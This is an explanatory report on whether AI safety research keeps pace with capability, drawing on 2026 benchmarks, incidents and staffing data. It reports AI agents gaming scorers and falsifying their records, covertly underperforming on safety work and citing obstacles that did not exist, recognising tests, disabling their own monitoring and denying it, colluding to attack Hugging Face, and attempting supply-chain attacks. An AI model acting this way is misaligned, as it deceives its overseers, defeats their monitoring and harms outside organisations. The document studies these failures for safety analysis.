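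### Work that experts have to judge

Much alignment research has no score, so somebody has to judge which dangers deserve attention, whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and whether the evidence justifies trusting a system in untested situations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one part of this judgment, the ability to tell a good research proposal from a bad one.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked that proposal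 60 percent of the time, and the worst model did so about 41 percent of the time.

Even 60 percent may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 were guessing independently, at least one would reach 60 percent about four times in ten. Fable's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is one sign of real ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to rank the models, but scores show no clear upward trend among models released between late 2025 and mid-2026.

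Part of the failure looks fixable. Fable was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

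Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another on 53 percent of pairs, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The 77 percent applies only to the clearest cases. Most of the proposals may have been about equally good, or the researchers may have needed more time. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable had no web search. If experts still disagreed this much after careful study, people as well as AI would struggle to steer the field, and adding researchers would speed it up less than in proportion to their number.

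Better scores on known failures may therefore not reduce the larger problem. Agents improve by trial and error, which doesn't work when nobody can recognize a good result. Slow results also limit trial and error. In the study of ten failures, agents could test about 150 methods in two days because each one trained for half an hour. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, five agents would need about 90 days to run the same number of trials. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability.

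*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible outcome worse than slow progress, in which agents produce safety research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers trust a system they should not. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help. Suppose one in five of their conclusions is wrong, and a safety argument needs ten conclusions that reviewers have accepted. The chance that the argument is sound then depends on what share of the errors reviewers catch, not on how fast the agents work. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, about 2 percent of the accepted conclusions are wrong, and the argument is sound 78 percent of the time. If reviewers catch only 30 percent, about 15 percent are wrong, and the argument is sound only 20 percent of the time.

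Agents can help people improve the reviewing, though. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on methods for evaluating AI research, such as ways of supervising stronger models and detecting hidden aims. Some of this work can be scored, because an experimenter can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether a method finds it. If planted flaws resemble the ones that arise naturally, scorable work could steadily reduce the part that experts have to judge. If they don't, researchers could become very good at finding planted flaws without getting much better at finding natural ones. Checking agents' work is already difficult on a small scale. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* uses three case studies from the research group Arcadia Impact to argue for better tools for inspecting what agents did and deciding whether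 the results are useful.

### Test scores over successive models

If alignment research is catching up with the problem, new models should behave better than old ones on the same tests. Comparable results are scarce because companies change their tests as models improve. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took a step toward common measurements by publishing the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Those tests compared models at only one point in time.

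OpenAI's short series of releases in the second half of 2026 shows a clear improvement in safety followed by little change. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), reports that Astra was significantly safer in high-risk scenarios than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and it took fewer destructive actions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also became worse at resisting disguised dangerous requests, and OpenAI had to adjust how it refused dangerous requests.

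Test recognition makes even the improvement uncertain. Let f be how often a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and a the share of tests that it recognizes. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, the failure rate that testers see is

f × (1 − a).

Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time in use, and the share of tests it passes because it recognizes them rises from 20 to 60 percent. Its measured failure rate falls from 8 to 4 percent, although it is no safer in use. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz says was already highly aware of tests. If the two models scored the same, the newer one could still be less safe. But recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, so more recognition doesn't prove that the newer model is less safe.

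OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes the evidence, including a bait test in which OpenAI hid an extra target inside the software that ran a set of difficult hacking problems. A model may leave the bait alone because it suspects a trap. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

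*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR caught Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated. The cheating also undermined METR's estimate of how long a task, in human working time, Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. More cheating can therefore make it harder to judge both a model's capabilities and its behavior.

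### Readable reasoning and interpretability

Testers could trust good behavior more if they knew why a model behaved well. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in mid-2026 that reasoning still revealed a lot. Chen and colleagues had another AI read the records of all 1,601 methods their agents proposed, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans, and some had written out how they would do so. The study reported no methods that came from cheating attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

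GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed much less. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when the model did safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Mowshowitz quotes their account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of these sessions the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag the behavior as misaligned. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

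Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide in this line of models. Whether other developers' models will follow depends partly on the cause. In a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says the decline is mostly or entirely unrelated to recurrent depth, a new technique that repeats some of a model's internal computation. Mowshowitz doubts this. If training or design choices are responsible, developers could reverse them with some loss of performance. For now, Mowshowitz notes, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

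Interpretability could replace some of the information that readers of a model's written reasoning lose, because it examines the computation itself. A recent tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about what is happening inside another model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed the one it had inherited. Twenty more models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

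A company that builds an oracle from the model it wants to audit may therefore miss the problem it is looking for. Starting from a model known to be safe would help, but someone would first have to establish that it is safe, and the oracle would still have to interpret the newer model. The result means that interpretability can't yet make up for less readable reasoning without an independent way to check the oracle. It doesn't show whether interpretability as a whole is catching up or falling behind.

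### Whether AI speeds up capability research more

Safety research can accelerate and still fall behind if AI helps capability research more. At first sight, experiments on research judgment suggest that it does. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI development. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). On the TASTE proposals, no model came close to the experts.

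The contrast partly reflects how much feedback the models get, and has less to do with safety and capability than it seems. TasteVal gives a model the problem and a number from each experiment, so it can correct its mistakes, while TASTE requires it to choose between two plans without running either. The best agents also beat people's ideas on safety problems when there was a score to improve. Estimates of how fast models are improving on TasteVal depend on the measure. The computing-power advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but final scores double only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

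Capability research without a clear score is hard for agents too. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of automated research cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to check. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments unaided, but the original authors reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents kept pursuing ideas that weren't working, even when their own reviews had found many of the faults the original authors found. Neither agent spent half its budget, so lack of money didn't hold them back.

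Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a task between these extremes, with a clear score but no method to start from. They asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent if one generously ignores how much its technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Newer models that already knew the published method did better but still did not match it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in having one.

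These studies examine only a few problems and are already a little out of date. METR judged that Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first released model that OpenAI rated "High" for the ability to improve AI. For now, in both alignment and capabilities research, agents greatly speed up the work whose results can be scored and help much less with the rest. Which field gains more depends on how much of its work can be scored.

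Capability research probably has the advantage, because its aim is usually a model that does better on tasks people can check. Suppose agents make the scorable share p of a field's work ten times as fast and leave the rest alone. The whole field then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/10).

If p is 80 percent for capability research and 50 percent for safety research, capability moves 3.6 times as fast and safety 1.8 times as fast. The number of safety results per year would rise, but safety researchers would get only half as much done as before for each step in capability, so each new model would arrive with less preparation. These shares are guesses, and better tests could raise the one for safety. If it reached 80 percent too, both fields would speed up equally.

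Agents may also perform worse on safety research for reasons unrelated to scoring. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capability research. Mowshowitz reports that it completed about 10 percent of the hidden requirements under the safety description and 16 percent under the capability description. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Since safety research often involves studying harmful behavior, he thought the model might find such tasks suspicious but avoid openly refusing them. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the gap.

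The direct loss of speed would be modest. If agents sped up scorable safety work by 6.25 times instead of ten (the same ratio as 10 to 16), safety research as a whole would move 1.7 times as fast instead of 1.8. The larger danger is that an agent's poor work could lead researchers to drop a method that would have succeeded, or to trust a test that misses a serious flaw.

A pause in capability research would change the comparison. In the example, a year without a pause produces what would have taken 1.8 years of safety research and 3.6 years of capability research at the old pace. If developers instead stopped building stronger models for a year but kept their agents working on safety, they would get the same amount of safety research with no new capability to make safe.

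## Observed behavior and capability of deployed AI systems

In 2026, several companies learned what happens when a company runs thousands of capable agents with access to real networks, which experiments on small models can't show. Their experience is evidence about how often an AI system misbehaves and how much harm it could do when it does. One can rise while the other falls.

### Rate of misbehavior and potential harm

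Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a year, misbehave seriously in two of every 1,000 and do $1,000 of damage each time. The expected harm is $2 million. The next generation misbehaves half as often, but it is more capable and has access to more systems, so each failure does three times as much damage. The expected harm is now

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $3,000 = $3 million.

Expected harm has risen by half, even though the new agents would look twice as safe on a test that only counts failures. To keep harm level, the failure rate would have had to fall to a third of its old value. If companies also gave the new agents twice as many tasks, expected harm would double to $6 million.

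Average failure rates don't show the cases that matter most for transition risk, which are rare failures by systems capable of serious harm. If a system has the skill to shut down a power grid, one failure in a million tasks may be too many, whereas a system without that skill won't shut one down however often it misbehaves.

Potential harm grows mainly with model capability rather than with time. If developers held capability fixed for a year and halved the rate of misbehavior, expected harm would halve too. Rising harm from one model to the next may therefore only mean that fixes are falling behind capability at the present speed, and it doesn't prove that a later transition would be more dangerous. But capability is hard to hold fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more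 computing power, so a model can become more dangerous without retraining as people spend more on running it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents

The largest known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of them, usually ones with tasks that were accidentally impossible, found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board over five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Together they aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

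Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. At least one refused, and a reader in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for its name so that people could honor it.

The rate of misbehavior depends heavily on which agents are included in the total. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5 percent of them joined the attack. Among agents that used the message board, 58 percent joined. The lower rate helps predict how often an agent will misbehave in an ordinary test, while the higher rate describes what agents did once they were in contact with others that were already cheating.

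Cooperation also increased the harm the agents could do. METR found that together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The calculation in the $3 million example treats failures as separate events, so it would underestimate the danger from hundreds of agents failing together, and tests of a single agent would miss that danger entirely.

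Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board for months of training, and that the company detected this only after the break-in. The agents also worked on altering the records of their own actions, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read those records. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained successful falsification, all of it small.

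The investigation had limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the forecasters in Lifland's poll, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

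By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of the June cases, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

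On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In each, an agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases did less visible damage than the break-in, but they may matter more for the future because developers depend on monitoring to discover other problems.

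Other developers' models have misbehaved too. Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own systems after the Hugging Face attack and reported similar escapes, according to a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders that Mowshowitz reproduces. During a routine AISI test of hacking ability, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

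### Why counting incidents misleads

The public knew of far more incidents at the end of 2026 than at the start, but that doesn't show that agents had become more likely to misbehave. The number of reported incidents is roughly

tasks × rate of misbehavior × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose use triples, the rate of incidents per task halves, and companies disclose twice as large a share of the incidents they notice. Reports would then triple even though each task had become safer. Reports can also fall while the danger rises, if agents become better at hiding what they do and fewer people notice.

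OpenAI's 19 cases show how delays in disclosure distort the apparent timing of incidents. Most of the events happened before the Hugging Face attack, but plotting them by publication date would show a surge in the autumn. Plotting them by event date would suggest that behavior improved after June, which could also be wrong because the company may not yet have found or published later cases. News of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach the government concerned.

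The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic and Meta found theirs by searching after the July attack, and a similar search a year earlier might have turned up others. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. That shows cheating was common by then, but not whether it was becoming more or less common.

A better comparison puts successive models in the same situation. AISI ran simulations in which a model could attack outside software without permission, and found in September that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's announcement, which described Astra as excelling at "respecting task boundaries", with outside tests that found the model exceeding them.

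Both findings could be correct. Astra took fewer destructive actions than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, and it may misbehave less in most ordinary work but more when a hacking task is difficult. If so, its misbehavior has become less frequent on average but more frequent where it could do the most harm. AISI's result should count for more in judging the risk of catastrophe, though a simulation can differ from real use, and a model may act differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

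### Hacking ability in April and December

Evidence on potential harm is clearer, because evaluators can switch off a model's safeguards and measure what it can do. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

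AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. The running times and costs in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the number of attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

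| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The samples are small, but chance can't explain the difference. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 on the harder network, so its true rate there is very probably above 78 percent. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is even more informative because both models were tested on the same network. Within a few months, the company's models went from no successes on that network to succeeding in every attempt.

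AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy, but a model beat it the first time the institute used it. The people best placed to judge AI's potential for harm therefore underestimated how fast that potential was growing.

Unlike a well-protected organization, the simulated network had no human defenders or real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

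In September, a separate test by the security company Irregular found an upper limit that AISI's range had not. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite." Attackers with Astra's abilities would thus have had much better odds against ordinary targets than attackers with Sol's, but little chance, at that point, against the best-protected ones.

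AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long an expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat the faster trend. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, and doing so every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. If potential harm grew in proportion, the rate of misbehavior would have to fall by 65 percent a year in the slower case and 83 percent in the faster one to keep expected harm constant. Harm may grow more slowly than task length, because defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

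Safeguards against misuse in the public versions of the models have improved. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated in December 2025 that testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. But the testers found a way around the rules of every system they tested, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems.

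Safeguards on the leading models also protect people only until models without them catch up. Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, so users can remove their protections. AISI found that these models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects abilities like Astra's to be available in open models during 2027. Some of the harm has already occurred. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. People directed at least some attacks of this kind, so they are evidence about potential harm rather than about how often AI systems misbehave on their own.

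### Is general capability accelerating?

Hacking might be a special case, since a program can check whether an attack worked and models learn quickly from that kind of feedback. Progress on broader measures has also sped up, though less dramatically. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, that five-point gain would have taken about four months.

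Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, including the index. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't establish the growth rate. The data also don't show whether one improved method caused the acceleration or whether AI had begun to speed up its own development.

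That distinction matters for timing because a single improvement may run out, while AI that helps build better AI could keep shortening the time available for safety work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this kind of acceleration over 11 weeks, using staff interviews and internal data that included results for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the index, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

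METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, which implies that other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old rate. Staff estimates were far higher: users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these quick, informal answers as very weak evidence. Even an accurate figure for one person's work would not apply to the whole company, which may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish.

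METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own doubts, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have exaggerated its acceleration.

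Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the causes could hand others "a road map" for going faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

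The estimate surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also says that progress in the public models could be a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models.

In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind also reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive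 self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Google's October report deserves more weight than the remark because only the report included measurements. Its conclusion may still have been out of date by late November, and companies may benefit from AI to different degrees. Together, the estimates make some acceleration at the frontier likely, but they don't prove a doubling across the industry.

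Measuring the trend is also getting harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its estimates become unreliable for tasks that take a person more than 16 hours, because its test includes too few tasks of that length. The Zero Energy test took five months to build and was useful for one round of testing. If models outgrow tests faster than new ones can be built, developers will know less about each model's potential for harm when they release it.

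### Warnings and fixes

Lifland thought a later transition might bring more warning shots, and several occurred in 2026. On the hopeful reading, people learned from these incidents while the direct damage was small compared with what a more capable system might do. The July attack revealed a kind of cooperation that tests of isolated agents would have missed. Other companies then checked their own models. AISI changed the security of its evaluations after its own incident, and the attacks strengthened proposals to slow development. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it increased its testing of safeguards and security.

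Such lessons lower the risk only if they lead to working fixes quickly enough. Suppose potential harm triples in a year, and each working fix cuts the rate of misbehavior by a quarter. Four fixes would reduce that rate to 32 percent of its old level, so expected harm would fall slightly, to 95 percent of its old level. With only two fixes, expected harm would rise by 69 percent. If capability advanced twice as fast, so that potential harm rose ninefold, it would take eight fixes in the year to keep expected harm from rising.

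Fixing a failure also requires finding its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address that. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. News of the Medicare breach took three months to reach the Australian government. If Anthropic's pace is typical, developers now make about as much progress in three months as they previously made in six. By the time people understand an incident, developers may have moved on to a model that fails in a different way.

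Warnings may also become rarer as models improve. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and mostly failed to alter their records. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. That may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI caught two agents weakening its monitoring after July, and less capable models will keep making visible mistakes. But a system that could hide an attack of this size would give no warning, so a year without known attacks would not be good evidence of safety unless monitoring had also improved.

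So far, the growth in potential harm is better documented than the fixes. AISI measured a large rise in hacking ability within months, while OpenAI still lacked a satisfying explanation for its October cases. Astra did poorly in AISI's simulations, but OpenAI was already evaluating the model by August, so the result does not show that the lessons from the July attack were ineffective. It would be a fairer test if AISI ran the same simulations on models that begin training after the attack.

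## Growth of the safety field, company disclosure and regulation

Fixing failures takes people, money and a way to make companies act on research findings. Forethought expects the resources for safety work to grow over time, and that growth is a large part of the case that a later transition would be safer. Several groups have tried to measure this growth.

### How many people work on AI safety

A count posted online in 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy. The same person's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the total grew by about 40 percent a year and the number in technical work by 26 percent.

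The counts are rough. The person who made them listed every organization they knew of and guessed how many people at each worked on safety, using staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The 2025 list included organizations missing from the earlier one, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching. A curve fitted to the 2025 list alone gives growth of 21 percent a year for technical staff, but it assumes that every organization has always been its present size, which overstates past staff numbers and understates growth. The true rate for technical staff is probably between 20 and 30 percent a year.

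One reader guessed that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees to 3,000 between 2021 and 2025, a rate of nearly 80 percent a year, though not all of them do research. If safety staff grow by 26 percent a year and capability staff by 35 percent, the safety field will be ten times as large in a decade, but its share of the total will have halved.

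Whether the number of safety staff or their share of the AI workforce matters depends on the problem. If alignment consists of a fixed set of puzzles, ten times as many people should solve them sooner. If each new model brings new failures to find and fix, the number of safety staff has to grow as fast as the number of people building the models.

Published research suggests that safety's share of AI research is rising. In one count, a language model classified 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3 percent) in 2019 to 999 (8.3 percent) in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, but only 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine were about ways to control a model that might be misaligned. AI companies keep much of their capability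 research secret, so safety probably makes up a smaller share of all AI research than of published papers.

The best public estimate of how many people work on safety at leading AI companies comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles in early 2026. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but did not offer another, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work. Even if the true number is twice as high, safety staff make up only about 7 percent of employees.

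A company can expand its safety staff quickly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Glass.ai had counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so on that count the company is roughly doubling its safety staff. At the growth rates above, the entire technical field added only about 130 to 160 people a year.

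Many of the first group came from teams that train and run models, so the move shifts people from capability research to safety. Some will do security work, such as protecting models from theft, which wouldn't make a model's aims safer. Anthropic could also reverse the move.

Growth outside the companies is slower because organizations have to train people first. GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships, and alumni of its programs went to places including the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Its director still describes expertise inside key institutions, especially government, as "uncomfortably scarce."

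AI companies also hire away outside experts. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Google DeepMind or Anthropic's research institute. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary. These hires can make a company better informed, but they leave fewer independent experts able to criticize it.

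The safety field is also growing unevenly between countries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* finds that independent safety groups in China have almost no money, largely because charity law makes them hard to fund. Technical safety research there continues to grow. If a delay let Chinese developers take the lead, much of the safety expertise built up in California and London might be of little use to the leading company.

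### Safety funding and its dependence on AI wealth

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, according to the grant platform Manifund. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, another funder, directed over $60 million that year, more than twice its 2024 figure. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. One public database lists $2.8 billion in safety grants since 2003.

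Investment in AI companies is far larger. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count of 29 new research labs that raised $23 billion in two years. That is about 33 times Coefficient Giving's commitment per year. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. That is 29 times the total of all the grants in the database. These comparisons exaggerate the imbalance, because investors' money also pays for customer service and for the companies' own safety teams. No company publishes what it spends on safety.

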